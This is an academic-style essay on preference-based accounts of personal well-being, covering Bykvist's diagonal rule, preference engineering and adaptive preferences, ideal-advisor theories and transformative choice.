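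The comparativist could reply that the numbers −20 and 20 have no meaning outside their own rows, so the supposed difference between the lives is not real. This is hard to accept, because detesting one's life involves feelings and a motive to escape it, and an account that ignores these loses much of what made a person's attitudes seem relevant to her good. Bykvist considers a different defence for Case 4, that preventing regret matters more than giving someone a life she favours. But Case 5 involves no regret, since the person never prefers the life she does not have. Even if the comparativist could explain both cases, she would still have to deal with the circle of three lives.

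Perhaps we should value a life by adding up how strongly each possible self favours or disfavours it. If we count every logically possible self, the totals are useless, because for each self that favours a life, another possible self disfavours it just as strongly. The theorist has to restrict the count, for example to the selves that the person could really become.

Even then, the totals can change for strange reasons. Suppose both rows are (0, 20), so the person would love w2 and be indifferent to w1, and w2 leads by 40 to 0. Then a third life becomes available, in which her attitudes to w1 and w2 would be 50 and 5. The totals become 50 and 45, so w1 overtakes w2, although neither life would be any different for the person living it. Pooling also makes the detested life and the loved one equal in Case 5, because both columns add up to zero.

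A defender could give extra weight to a person's attitude to the life she is living. Any amount of extra weight puts w2 ahead in Case 5. In the example with a third life, doubling that weight puts w2 ahead by 65 to 50, but a strong enough attitude in the third life would reverse the order again. To rule out such reversals, the defender must give outside attitudes no weight.

A theory of regret compares attitudes along a row instead of down a column. Its simplest version starts with how strongly a person favours her life while living it. If she would rather have a different life, it subtracts the gap between her attitude to that life and her attitude to her own. With rows (5, 2) and (10, 5), she favours her own life with strength 5 in both w1 and w2. But in w2 she favours w1 with strength 10, so the value of w2 falls to 5 − (10 − 5) = 0 and w1 comes out better. This seems a sensible way to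 break the tie.

A problem arises if regret can outweigh everything else. To the rows (0, 20) and (0, 20), we can add a third life to which she would be indifferent while living w1 but have an attitude of 100 while living w2. Her regret is then 20 in w1 and 80 in w2, so the values of those lives are −20 and −60. Although she strongly favours w2 and is indifferent to w1, w2 is now bad for her, and worse than w1, because while living it she can think of a blissful alternative that may be impossible to reach.

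Using regret only to break ties avoids this result, but Bykvist has a second objection. The numbers in the grid represent attitudes to whole lives, including any regret they contain. Dennis McKerlie, whose work Bykvist discusses, gives the example of someone who is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets never having written a book that expressed his best ideas. His regret matters, but his attitude to having that career *and* regretting the unwritten book already takes it into account, so subtracting it again would count it twice.

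A defender of regret might say that missing a preferred life is bad even if nobody feels bad about it. Bykvist replies that "the absence of a good does not make a bad". If missing each favoured life were bad for a person, even her favourite life would be bad for her in many respects, because she would be missing all the others.

### The diagonal rule

Bykvist's own solution is to compare how strongly a person would favour each life while living it, ignoring her attitudes to the lives she would not be living. These attitudes are the numbers on the grid's diagonal from top left to bottom right. One life is better for her than another if and only if she would favour it more while living it than she would favour the other while living that one. A life she would favour is better than one she would be indifferent to, which is better than one she would disfavour. If she would disfavour both lives,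 the better one is the one she would disfavour less.

| Case | Attitude to w1 while living it | Attitude to w2 while living it | Better life by the rule | Life she prefers while living w2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career (Oxford, Sweden) | 0 | 8 | w2 | w2 |
| Marriage (married, single) | −2 | 6 | w2 | w1 |
| Case 4 | 0 | 6 | w2 | w1 |
| Case 5 | −20 | 20 | w2 | neither |

In the marriage case, the rule favours single life by 6 to −2. If the woman stays single, she will prefer marriage to the life she has, by 8 to 6, and may spend years believing she made a mistake. According to Bykvist, her feelings about a marriage she never had are irrelevant to how good it would have been for her. If she had married, she would have disfavoured her life.

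The diagonal rule still uses her preferences, but it removes the feedback loop from the verdict. It uses facts of the form "if she married, she would feel like this about her life", which are the same before she decides and after either decision. The function F, by contrast, takes the life she is leading as its input. Under the diagonal rule, marrying would change which life she prefers but not which life is better for her, so she can apply the rule while deliberating, without first predicting what she will do.

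Circular rankings cannot arise either, because the rule gives each life a single place on one scale. Bykvist's later paper uses the same three-life profile, but with periods of one life instead of whole lives. In each period, the person's attitude to that period is 2, and her attitudes to the other two are 3 and 1. She would always rather be in another period, but under the diagonal rule all three are equally good for her.

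### Comparing strength between possible selves

The rule has to compare attitudes across rows, and many economists are wary of such comparisons. But the four cases above require only the sign of each attitude, so Bykvist has to assume only that being glad of one's life is better than being indifferent to it or disliking it.

Strength matters when the person would favour both lives, or disfavour both. Bykvist takes an example from Thomas Nagel about two periods of one life. A young person favours his adventurous youth more than the quiet old age he expects, but when he is old, he favours his quiet life more than his adventurous past. Bykvist gives the young man the row (4, 1) and the old man the row (1, 2), so youth is the better period by 4 to 2. If we multiply the old man's row by three, it becomes (3, 6). Old age is now better by 6 to 4, although his preferences between the periods are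 unchanged, so preferences within each row cannot show which scale is right.

Bykvist defends the comparison by pointing out that people make similar ones all the time. We may say that a certain woman loves her partner more than a certain man loves his, and we understand this even if we disagree about how to measure it. He also suggests that favouring something can be defined as preferring it to something one is indifferent to. How strongly one favours it is then the strength of that preference. Comparativists who want to settle conflicts between possible selves also need to compare the strengths of preferences, so he thinks they are no better off than he is.

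That reply works against a comparativist with an ambitious theory, but not against one who accepts having no answer when the selves disagree. It also leaves open how to measure the strength of a preference. Voorhoeve describes a familiar method that assigns 1 to the outcome a person most prefers and 0 to the one they least prefer. An outcome in between gets 0.8 if the person would be indifferent between it and a gamble with a 0.8 chance of the best outcome and a 0.2 chance of the worst. Treating these numbers as strengths assumes that everyone's best outcome is equally good for them. The scale also has no fixed point that marks indifference, so it cannot reproduce the verdicts that depend only on the signs of preferences.

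In a related dispute, Barrett argues that subjectivists can meaningfully compare well-being between people only if they measure it by satisfied desires rather than satisfied preferences. That supports Bykvist's decision to start from favouring. Van der Deijl and Brouwer accept Barrett's conclusion but object that no desire theory plausibly explains how satisfied and frustrated desires add up when someone gains or loses desires. Barrett replies that a *totalist* theory, which sums over a person's desires, can do so. The dispute matters for the diagonal rule because possible selves may differ in which desires they have as well as in how strong their desires are.

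### Attitudes that change within a life

Attitudes change during real marriages, but the grid assumes they stay constant. Bykvist's later paper lets them change. The rows and columns now stand for periods of one life, and a period is good for someone if she favours it during that period. Bykvist argues that this fits Railton's requirement that a person's good must engage her. A period she favours only beforehand or afterwards does not engage her at the time.

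The rule also lets us compare periods of her life that she could not compare herself. As a child she may be too young to imagine adult life, and as an adult she may be too old to remember childhood. The grid then lacks her attitude in each period to the other, but the rule uses only her attitude in each period to that period itself.

Attitudes to other times still matter in some way, because people care about the order of events. Someone who has a miserable childhood may wish for a fulfilling adulthood and get it. Bykvist thinks that getting what she always wanted makes her life *as a whole* better, without making her childhood or any other single period better. He reaches the same conclusion about a writer who falls into a coma just before his masterpiece is published, and about an artist who was depressed when she did her best work and comes to appreciate it in old age.

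This addition makes the original rule harder to apply, because comparing two lives in which attitudes change now requires weighing these benefits to the whole life against how well each period went. Bykvist mentions several factors that may affect how much the benefits count, including how long an attitude lasted and how closely the earlier self is connected to the later one, but he does not specify the weights.

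Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, questions whether the diagonal is the right place to look even for a single period. Suppose a young self has attitudes of 10 to youth and −5 to old age, while the old self has −3 to youth and 7 to old age. Moreno separates two questions:

- How well off is she at a given time? This depends on all the attitudes she has at that time, so we add along a row. She is at 5 when young and 4 when old.
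- How good is a given period for her? This depends on all her attitudes to it, whenever she has them, so we add down a column. Youth scores 7 and old age scores 2.

Both methods give the same total of 9 for the life. The diagonal numbers, 10 and 7, answer neither question.

Bykvist argued against adding along rows with a case whose rows are (−2, 2) and (−4, 4). Each row adds up to zero, so the person seems no better off in old age than in youth, although she disliked her youth and likes her old age. Moreno replies that we have to know what her attitude to the other period involves. A young woman who loves grapes, and knows she will dislike them when she is old, probably doesn't care whether her old self has any. She only means that she would enjoy some now. If her attitudes to old age are all like this, only the diagonal matters, which may explain why counting only the diagonal seems natural.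 But if she really cares, while young, how her old age goes, Moreno sees no reason to ignore this when judging how well off she is in her youth.

This objection is stronger for periods within a life than for alternative lives. A person who reaches old age has lived through both youth and old age, so her youthful hopes about old age can come true. The woman who stays single never has the marriage that she favours with strength 8. At most, her favouring goes unsatisfied, and Bykvist has argued that missing a good is not itself bad. His original rule for comparing possible lives could therefore still hold even if Moreno is right about periods.

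### The cost of rejecting Dominance

The diagonal rule keeps World-Bound Well-Being and gives up Dominance. Bykvist's main defence is that Dominance goes wrong in cases like Case 4, where the person would be indifferent to the life that both selves prefer if she lived it. His later paper gives a starker example, with periods in place of lives and the rows (−2, −4) and (4, 2). She prefers the earlier period at both times, but she disfavours it while living through it and favours the later one while living through that. It is plausible that the later period is better for her. He also rejects the weaker principle that one period can be better for her than another only if she prefers it during at least one of them. The numbers in Case 5 violate it, because she is indifferent between the two periods at each time, yet detests living through one and loves living through the other.

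These examples all involve a change from favouring to indifference or dislike. A critic can find a harder case in an example Bykvist uses to introduce regret, where the rows are (5, 2) and (20, 10). The person favours both lives whichever she lives, and in both she prefers w1. The diagonal rule nevertheless makes w2 better, by 10 to 5. That verdict depends entirely on comparing the strength of attitudes between her possible selves, and someone who doubts that comparison has little reason to overrule a preference both selves share.

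Perhaps Dominance should apply only when the person would favour both lives whichever she lived. That would avoid the contradiction in Case 4, but the circle would remain, because all the numbers in Bykvist's version of it are positive. Dominance could instead apply only when exactly two lives are available, but then adding a third option could change which of the original two was better for her. So a defender of Dominance has an example in which the diagonal rule looks wrong, but no general theory to replace it.

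Voorhoeve's objection concerns a person's interest in choosing what to care about. Paul is a struggling artist who could become a successful banker and acquire a banker's preferences. By his present preferences, life as a struggling artist has a value of 0.8 and life as a contented banker only 0.3. If he became a banker, he would value that life at 1. Judging each life by the preferences he would have in it therefore ranks banking above art, by 1 to 0.8. Paul disagrees with this ranking, even though he knows he would be content as a banker, because he wants to go on caring about art.

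Voorhoeve calls preferences of this kind *extended* because they cover which preferences to have as well as which circumstances to live in. People committed to a cause or a friendship usually want to keep caring about it, and that wish is a large part of being committed. Bykvist can reply that the banker also has extended preferences, which are no less informed than the artist's, and that the artist's opinion should not determine how good the banker's life is for the banker. That is a fair answer to the question of how well each life would go, but it is less satisfying for Paul, who already has one of the two sets of preferences and has to decide whether to give it up.

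Voorhoeve also rejects judging by Paul's present preferences, because if Paul did become a banker, his life would be assessed by values he no longer held. Averaging does not help either. If Paul had been an artist for thirty years and a banker for ten, an average weighted by time could imply that evening classes in art appreciation would be good for him, although he now saw no value in them. Voorhoeve suggests assessing lives by a list of goods that people with different values can recognise, such as health, friendship and success in one's main aims. The list would also include the conditions people need to maintain or develop the preferences they want to have. If we measure only how much each self likes its own life, those conditions count only when they lead to greater satisfaction. Helping Paul become a banker would then count as better for him than helping him remain an artist if a banker's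 preferences are easier to satisfy.

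## Improving the verdict by changing the preferences

Paul drifts into a banker's preferences through the company he keeps or the passing of time. Someone could also produce new preferences on purpose, to get a better verdict. If we judge each life by the preferences the person holds in it, we can improve the verdict by giving her more of what she wants or by making her want what she already has, a method called *preference engineering*.

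In a hypothetical case, a woman lives in a dull inland flat and longs for the sea. She can spend her savings on a small house on the coast, or stay where she is and take a pill that makes her love the flat.

| | Attitude to the coast | Attitude to the flat |
|---|---|---|
| While living on the coast | 6 | 1 |
| While living in the flat, after the pill | 2 | 9 |

Staying wins by 9 to 6 when each life is judged by the preferences she would have in it, although the flat is as dull as ever. The diagonal rule gives the same verdict, and a stronger pill could turn the 9 into 90. Checking whether an option is self-endorsing does not reveal the problem, because she would rank the flat first after taking the pill. Rejecting comparisons of strength between possible selves does not help either. If she would dislike life in the flat without the pill and like it with the pill, a theory based only on whether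 she favours her life already implies that the pill turns a bad life into a good one.

### Arneson's pill and Dorsey's reply

John Rawls complained in 1982 that anyone who cared only about overall satisfaction would be ready "to abandon attachments and loyalties" whenever this promised more of it. Richard Arneson made a similar point in 2006, using himself as the example. He is married to Sam and devoted to his family, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. He imagines a pill that would instantly remove these desires and leave him wanting only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. These are easy to get, so the pill would increase the overall satisfaction in his life. If satisfaction is what makes a life good, it seems that he should take the pill, and that people in general should form whichever desires are easiest to satisfy.

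A forum post, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, changes the example so that the pill leaves Arneson wanting only to learn about the world. He would leave Sam and everyone else and spend his days happily reading science. Some readers may object to the original pill only because they look down on sermons and television, and this version removes that reason for objecting.

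Dale Dorsey replied in 2019 that a preference-based account of value does not lead to this advice by itself. The advice follows only with further premises, which a defender of the account can contest. The argument needs at least these two:

- *New satisfactions count.* If a person acquires a desire on purpose and satisfies it, her life goes better, just as it does when she satisfies a desire she already had.
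- *Reasons follow value.* As far as her own good is concerned, a person has most reason to do whatever would make her life go best.

Someone who rejects the second premise can accept that the pill would make Arneson's life better but deny that he has most reason to take it. Perhaps he owes it to himself, or to his attachments, to honour what he already cares about. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, calls Dorsey's theory "purely practical", meaning that it concerns what people have reason to do and need not change the account of what is good for them.

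This reply explains why Arneson may refuse the pill, but it has an odd consequence for other people. If the pill would make his life better, a friend who cared only about how well his life went should hope that he swallows it by accident. The forum post raises a similar objection to moral rules against manipulating people. If the manipulation would be better for the person, it is unclear what part of that person's own good the rule protects.

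### When changing a preference seems right

Two cases in Zinke's *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* suggest that a ban on all preference engineering would go too far. She discusses preference utilitarianism, the moral theory that an action is good if and only if it maximises the overall satisfaction of preferences. She is therefore asking what is morally right, which may differ from what is best for one person.

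In Zinke's first case, a teenage girl longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice, and singing lessons won't help. Since her parents cannot make the wish come true, Zinke thinks they should try to change it, perhaps by encouraging an interest in painting or sport, or by introducing her to punk music. In the second, a couple can afford only one honeymoon trip. One wants the sea, the other wants the mountains, and both want to go together. Both can get what they want only if at least one of them changes their preference, so a friend who aims at satisfaction should try to bring that about.

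The girl's case is appealing partly because of her parents' methods. They offer her other things to do, and she finds out whether she likes them. Hypnosis might produce just as much satisfaction, but fewer people would approve of it. A theory that counts only satisfaction cannot explain why the method matters.

People's preferences about their own preferences don't reliably protect them from this kind of change. The girl may want to be a pop star and also want nobody to interfere with that ambition. Changing the ambition would then frustrate the second preference, so Zinke answers that the parents should change the second preference first. If she also has a preference against changing that one, they should start with that preference, and if the series never ends, they should change all the relevant preferences at once. A preference that nobody interfere with *this very preference* would be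 harder to get around, because nobody could change it without violating it, but satisfying enough other preferences could outweigh that violation.

Zinke then imagines a *preference adjustment machine*, which deletes every unsatisfied preference a person has and gives her the strongest possible preference for whatever is the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, for example, the person will passionately want it to be even. Connecting everyone to the machine would maximise satisfaction among existing people, so preference utilitarianism requires it. Zinke finds this counterintuitive, and notes that the machine seems no better if it can only alter existing preferences, not create new ones.

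Zinke limits such changes with a Preference Principle, which requires satisfying people's actual preferences first and changing them only if satisfying them is impossible. By "actual" she means the preferences they already have, which a theorist may still restrict to intrinsic and ideal ones. This principle permits the parents' efforts and rules out the machine in ordinary cases. But Zinke doubts that a preference utilitarian can justify it. The natural reasons for satisfying existing preferences first are that people should determine their own preferences, or that their autonomy or identity matters, and a theory that values only satisfaction provides no natural basis for these reasons.

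The words "only if impossible" are also a problem. Zinke says that we should feed a starving man instead of making him want to die. But if no food can reach him, the principle taken literally seems to imply that we should make him want to die.

### Wants that shrink to fit

Poverty and oppression often put what people want out of reach, and sometimes people then come to want less without anyone deliberately changing their preferences. Philosophers call the resulting preferences *adaptive preferences*. (Von Weizsäcker's condition of the same name is different and does not require poor circumstances.) Jon Elster's 1983 book on the subject, *Sour Grapes*, takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

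Suppose a family keeps a girl out of school, and she grows up wanting nothing more than to run a household, which she does. If her present preferences determine what is good for her, she is doing well. By that standard, a government might even improve the lives of girls like her more cheaply by lowering their hopes than by building schools.

A theorist could refuse to count preferences formed in this way. Voorhoeve accepts that coercion, oppression or an unduly limiting environment might discredit a person's later view of her own welfare, and he sets such cases aside. But everyone's surroundings limit what they come to want. A theorist seems to need some idea, independent of the preferences in question, of what is good for people in order to say which limits are undue.

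Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for its holder from one point in time and bad for her from another. Her argument relies on transformative experiences, which change a person deeply enough to alter what she cares about. If such an experience gives someone an adaptive preference, getting what she now wants can be better for her than getting what she would have wanted had she developed differently. Before the experience, however, a different transformation might have been the better prospect. Terlazzo argues that both claims hold across the most widely defended accounts of well-being, not just preference-based ones.

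In the example, running a household may now be better for the woman than a career in law that would not interest her. Yet going to school and developing other ambitions may have been better for her when she was a girl. These judgements do not conflict, because they compare different options at different times. Her later contentment does not excuse her family, because they made their decision when she was still a girl. If an evening school opens when she is forty, she could again develop new ambitions, and her present contentment does not settle whether she should enrol.

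### Counting only existing desires

The other premise of Arneson's argument was that satisfying new desires counts. Brian Barry, a political philosopher, suggested in 1989 that a defender of desires could favour satisfying the desires people already have while being neutral about creating new desires and satisfying them. He modelled this on the view that we should make existing people happy but have no reason to create more happy people. Dietz calls Barry's position *reactive* and the opposite view, on which acquiring new satisfied desires is a benefit in itself, *proactive*.

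Some examples strongly favour the reactive view. Derek Parfit imagined injecting someone with a drug that makes her wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose, which she can always satisfy at once. Christoph Fehige imagined painting a tree near the Sydney Opera House red and giving Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. It is hard to believe that either woman is better off. Connie Rosati argues more generally that a thing does not suit someone merely because a neurosurgeon or a hypnotist has made her care about it, since "she has been made to fit".

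The forum post adds an argument against judging Arneson's pill by the desires it would create. A person can be wrong about her own good because she ignores feelings she will have later, as children often do. But if Arneson refuses the pill, he will never have the desires that approve of it, so he is not neglecting any part of himself, now or in the future, by giving them no weight.

The proactive view also has intuitive support. Heathwood points out that introducing a friend to a hobby she will come to love seems to benefit her. A defender of the reactive view can reply that the friend probably already wanted enjoyable ways to spend her time, and that the hobby satisfies that desire. This reply works less well for a newborn baby, who has no significant desires about the distant future. A long and happy life would still seem to benefit the baby greatly, and most of the satisfactions in that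 life would come from desires the baby does not have yet.

Dietz finds a further difficulty in how the reactive view treats a desire once someone has it. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis did not benefit her, getting the book now seems to benefit her. A bystander who could not prevent the hypnosis also seems to benefit her by ordering the book in advance. So the reactive theorist wants to say that the book benefits her but the hypnosis and the book together do not.

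The scores in the table below show why this is awkward. The first scoring method gives a life 1 point for each satisfied desire and subtracts 1 for each frustrated desire. The second only subtracts points for frustrated desires. The scores cover only the desire for the book.

| | Satisfied +1, frustrated −1 | Satisfied 0, frustrated −1 |
|---|---|---|
| No hypnosis | 0 | 0 |
| Hypnosis, and she gets the book | 1 | 0 |
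| Hypnosis, and she does not get the book | −1 | −1 |

On the first method, she gains from the book after the hypnosis, but she also gains from the hypnosis and the book together, as the proactive view implies. The second method gives the answers that the reactive theorist wants. Getting the book raises her score from −1 to 0, while the hypnosis and the book together leave it unchanged. Fehige defends a view of this kind, called *antifrustrationism*. A serious drawback is that no life can score above zero. Someone with a thousand satisfied desires and one frustrated desire scores −1 and so does worse than someone who never wanted anything.

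Dietz argues that every general version of the reactive view he examines has significant drawbacks, and that a purely practical theory like Dorsey's does not avoid them. A compromise would give existing desires extra weight but let a large enough gain from new ones outweigh them. The forum post rejects this compromise because it would still sometimes favour forcing the pill on Arneson against his wishes.

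### Caring about what one cares about

Paul's wish to go on caring about art is part of a wider argument by Voorhoeve against using preference satisfaction as a measure of welfare. Voorhoeve also imagines two gourmands who enjoy the same dishes to the same degree. One would gladly give up his taste for fine food in return for a taste for music, provided he had enough chances to hear it, but the other would not. Their preferences are identical when they choose from a menu, but if somebody gave each of them the new taste, one would get a change he wanted and the other would lose something he wanted to keep.

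Voorhoeve argues that a person who ranked her possible desires only by how easy they were to satisfy would have no real commitment to any cause or relationship. Yet Arneson attributes this attitude to satisfaction accounts.

Voorhoeve criticizes a standard that Arneson had defended in 1990, on which a person's welfare is the degree to which her ideally rational preferences about her own life are satisfied. Arneson called the good on this view "an empty basket", which each person fills according to her own considered evaluations. He found it appealing as a public standard because the state would not have to decide which way of life is best. It is less appealing in a case like Paul's, because no measure of satisfaction can match both the artist's and the banker's judgments about a change from one to the other.

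Voorhoeve's alternative, the list of widely recognised goods, would also include leisure and wealth. The standard objection is that a single list with the same weights for everyone does not fully respect each person's view of her own good. Voorhoeve replies that preference satisfaction does not either once preferences can change, so a list may come as close as any measure can.

That reply defends the list as a public standard, but a critic can still object that using the list abandons the preference-based account. Someone who cares nothing for leisure scores higher on the list when she gets more of it, which is hard to reconcile with Railton's idea that a person's good must be something she would find attractive. A preference theorist could accept the list as a rough measure of welfare while denying that it explains what makes a life good for someone.

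Preference engineering could also affect some scores on the list. Nobody becomes healthier or richer just by changing what she wants, but the list also includes job satisfaction, success in one's main endeavours and leading the life one wants with family and friends. After taking the pill, Arneson would enjoy his mindless work, succeed easily at watching television and want no life with Sam, so he might do well on all three. The pill would still take away his chance to keep the aims he now wants to have, and the verdict would depend on how much weight the list gave that loss.

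## Evaluators who must experience the lives they compare

Unlike Arneson's pill, which changes his desires without teaching him anything, experience can teach us something and change our desires at the same time. A woman who spends ten years in a convent learns what a religious life is like, and by the end she may care about different things than when she entered. Rosati (1995) opens *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* with choices like hers, between a religious and a secular life or between business and the arts. She asks how we are to compare the loves and hates we would have as the different people these choices would make us.

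An ideal advisor should be able to compare lives because she knows what each would be like. But if she can learn what some lives are like only by living them, doing so may change her. Her verdict will then reflect those changes as well as what she learned.

### Sobel's argument

Railton's theory is a *full information account*, because his advisor knows everything relevant about the lives open to the actual person. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable, although he later defended informed desires against a different objection. His central argument runs roughly as follows:

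1. A full information account ranks a person's possible lives by the preferences of a fully informed version of her.
2. To be fully informed, this version of her must know what it would be like for the actual person to live each life.
3. Nobody can know what some lives are like without living them.
4. So the informed self must live these lives, and as she lives each one she either remembers the others or does not.
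5. If she remembers them, she does not experience the later lives as the actual person would.
6. If she does not, she must recover her memories before she can compare the lives, and she may then be unable to judge them properly.
7. So there may be no informed self whose preferences could serve as the standard.

The argument depends on several claims about human psychology. The first is that an advisor must live some lives to know them, and cannot just read accurate reports. Reports are enough for many purposes, since nobody has to live beside an airport to know that the noise would wake her. But reports describe an experience by comparing it with others the reader has already had, and Sobel holds that some experiences give people information they could not get any other way.

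Frank Jackson's 1982 thought experiment supports the view that evaluators need experience as well as reports. Mary, a scientist, knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like. David Lewis thought that she gains the ability to imagine and recognise red but learns no new fact. Even if Lewis is right, reports would not be sufficient, because an advisor without that ability would still have only a faint idea of a life full of colour.

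A better imagination might give the advisor this ability without the experience. Sobel notes that Lewis's own theory of value required only that the idealised person have completely accurate powers of imagination, not that she know every truth. But what someone can imagine depends partly on what she can feel. A person who has never felt anything like deep religious devotion may need new emotional capacities to imagine a devout life accurately, and gaining them could change her preferences as much as living that life would.

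### Living the lives one after another

In the *serial* model, the advisor lives each life in turn and remembers them all. Its weakness is that the earlier lives change how she experiences the later ones. Sobel gives the example of first kisses. Each of a person's possible lives may contain a different one, but after the first few the advisor can no longer experience a kiss as someone who has never kissed anyone. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, makes the same point with the assassination of President Kennedy. If several of a man's possible lives include hearing the news, it will have its full effect on his idealised self only once.

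Whole lives have the same problem on a larger scale. An evaluator who remembers a marriage that ended in betrayal in one life will not enter a marriage in the next with the trust of someone who has lived only that life. Changing the order of the lives does not help, because only the first can be lived without memories of another.

Don Loeb raised a related problem in 1995. An advisor may need to go through the same life several times to compare it with others, and the repetition could make her bored, bitter or indifferent. Her boredom would then count against a life that the actual person would live only once.

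### Forgetting and remembering

Sobel thinks the most plausible way for the advisor to gain the experience is to forget each life before she starts the next. On this *amnesia* model, she can experience a first kiss as her first in every life, and no life becomes stale. The amnesia prevents feedback between lives by returning her to her earlier state before each one, so that one life cannot influence how she experiences another. Once she has lived them all, she regains her memories and compares the lives.

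Sobel objects that suddenly recalling a life may be very unlike living it. Suppose the advisor has lived one life as a devout nun and another as a contented atheist. As the nun, she felt that her prayers were answered. When both sets of memories return, she remembers that feeling, but she also remembers thinking, as the atheist, that nobody was listening. Her new outlook, formed by both lives, may prevent her from appreciating either one as she did while living it. The amnesia had stopped one life from influencing another, but that influence returns when she compares them.

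He also worries that the process might drive the advisor insane. A theorist can stipulate that the advisor stays sane, just as theorists stipulate that the advisor reasons without error. But perhaps nobody similar enough to the actual person could recover the memories of a thousand lifetimes and stay sane, in which case no suitable advisor exists. A defender may answer that we shouldn't judge an imagined being by human weaknesses. That is reasonable if the advisor only has to be clever, but less convincing if her preferences must show what is good for a particular human being, because, as Sobel argues, the limitations that idealisation removes help shape how we value things.

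The amnesia objection is weaker than it may look, since it shows only that the advisor *might* judge badly. We also remember our own past from a changed outlook, and we don't usually conclude that we cannot compare a year at school with a year at work. But a full information account gives the advisor's preferences much more authority than we give our memories. If her outlook after recollection determines what is good for the actual person, the theorist has to explain why that outlook should have this role, when it belongs to none of the lives that person could lead.

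### Too many idealised selves

It is also unclear which version of a person to idealise. Sobel called this the problem of too many voices, and Campbell illustrates it with a woman named Susan. We could give full information to Susan at 5, at 20, or at her present age of 50. Since a person's outlook changes over time, her informed selves may give conflicting advice.

Choosing one age seems arbitrary. It might be best to consult Susan at the end of her life, when she has the most experience, but at 50 she still has many possible futures and therefore many possible last selves. A theorist could combine their advice, but would need a rule for weighing one self's preferences against another's. The theorist could instead claim that full information would make all the selves agree, but would have to argue for this, and Sobel thinks such agreement is unlikely.

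J. David Velleman had raised a similar difficulty in 1988, which arises even at a single moment. No actual person could know everything, so giving her full information would require large changes to her psychology. These changes could be made in many ways, and each might produce an advisor with different desires. The question of what Susan would want "if she knew everything" may therefore have no single answer. In the serial model, for example, each order in which the advisor experiences the lives is a different way of informing her.

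### Would the advisor have any authority?

Rosati argues that even if a theorist solves these problems and identifies one sane, fully informed advisor, the actual person may have no reason to care what this advisor wants. Norlin (1995) explains the argument in a review of Rosati's paper. The argument begins from the requirement that a person's good connect with what she cares about, and this connection is a main attraction of preference-based accounts.

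Norlin gives the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her advisor must empathise with the friends to understand fully what this is like for them. If the person herself lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic advisor wants for her. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of her would want it.

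The comparison is not quite fair to ideal advisor theories, because the advisor does not simply pass on her own tastes. But her advice still depends on what *she* cares about. An empathetic advisor may want her actual self to be more considerate, even if the actual self loses something by it, and the actual self can ask why this stranger's concerns should determine her good. Norlin regards it as an empirical question whether real people would care what their advisors want.

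Rosati also argues that the account identifies a person with her current motivations, although she may hold ideals that conflict with them. A lazy person, for example, may want to become hard-working. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies by treating such ideals as part of a person's motivational system, so the advisor can start from them as well as the person's habits and cravings. But the advisor may still lose these ideals as she is educated, in which case the person has the same reason as before to distrust the result.

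Rosati also argues that the idea of the advisor may be incoherent. Norlin describes her example, a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness. Fully appreciating either life requires being a certain sort of person. To appreciate both, an advisor would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own on which to base a preference. Choosing between ice creams does not raise this problem, because a person's tastes will be the same whether she eats liquorice or peach.

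Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such a being is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He also points out that both arguments apply only when "full information" means everything there is to know about the options. A theorist could instead ask what a person would want if she knew everything *she* is capable of knowing, and Norlin suggests that Rosati might accept an account like this.

This more modest standard avoids turning the person into someone else, but it allows her limitations to affect what is good for her. If a woman cannot appreciate music because nobody taught her to listen, the theorist has to decide whether her capacities include those that lessons would give her. If they do, the theorist must again decide how much the lessons may change her. Another limit counts only the science of a person's own day as relevant information. Loeb objected that this would make her good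 depend implausibly on when she lived.

### Choosing before the experience

Actual people also have to choose between lives they have never lived. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some of these choices cannot be made rationally in the usual way, by imagining what each outcome would be like and weighing its value by its probability. She discusses experiences that transform people in two ways, by teaching them something they could not have learned otherwise and by changing their central preferences. Having a first child may be an example.

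Paul's best-known example is a chance to become a vampire. Your friends have already become vampires and say that they love their new lives, but that you cannot understand what it is like until you become one too. You cannot imagine the outcome well enough to give it a value. You also cannot simply trust your friends' enthusiasm, since becoming vampires may have given them the preferences that make them approve of it.

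Richard Pettigrew replied in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015) that a person who does not know how much she would value an outcome can treat this like any other uncertainty. She assigns a probability to each value it might have and takes the average. To use invented figures, suppose a woman gives her life without children a value of 5. From what she knows of parents similar to her, she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that parenthood would have a value of 12 for her, a 30 per cent chance of 4, and a 20 per cent chance of −5:

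0.5 × 12 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × (−5) = 6.2

Since 6.2 is greater than 5, she should have a child if nothing else matters to the decision. She can do this calculation without knowing what parenthood is like.

Paul answers that someone who relies on other people's reports to make such an important choice gives up something valuable, which is choosing from her own understanding of her future. Even so, Pettigrew's method seems to show that the choice can be rational. But the method doesn't settle what the figures mean. If 12 is how much she would value parenthood once she was a parent, the method compares different selves' attitudes to their own lives, as Bykvist's diagonal rule does, and needs a scale common to those selves. If 12 is how much parenthood matters by her present preferences, the parents she has asked may not be able to tell her the figure.

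### Doing without a complete or perfect ranking

Sobel assumes that an account of well-being must have an informed self who can compare every pair of lives. This requirement may be too strong. A definition of baldness that classified everyone as clearly bald or clearly not bald would be suspicious, because baldness has no sharp boundary. An account of what is good for a person might likewise leave some lives unranked. We could call one life better than another only if every suitable informed version of the person would prefer it, and say that the two cannot be compared if these versions disagree.

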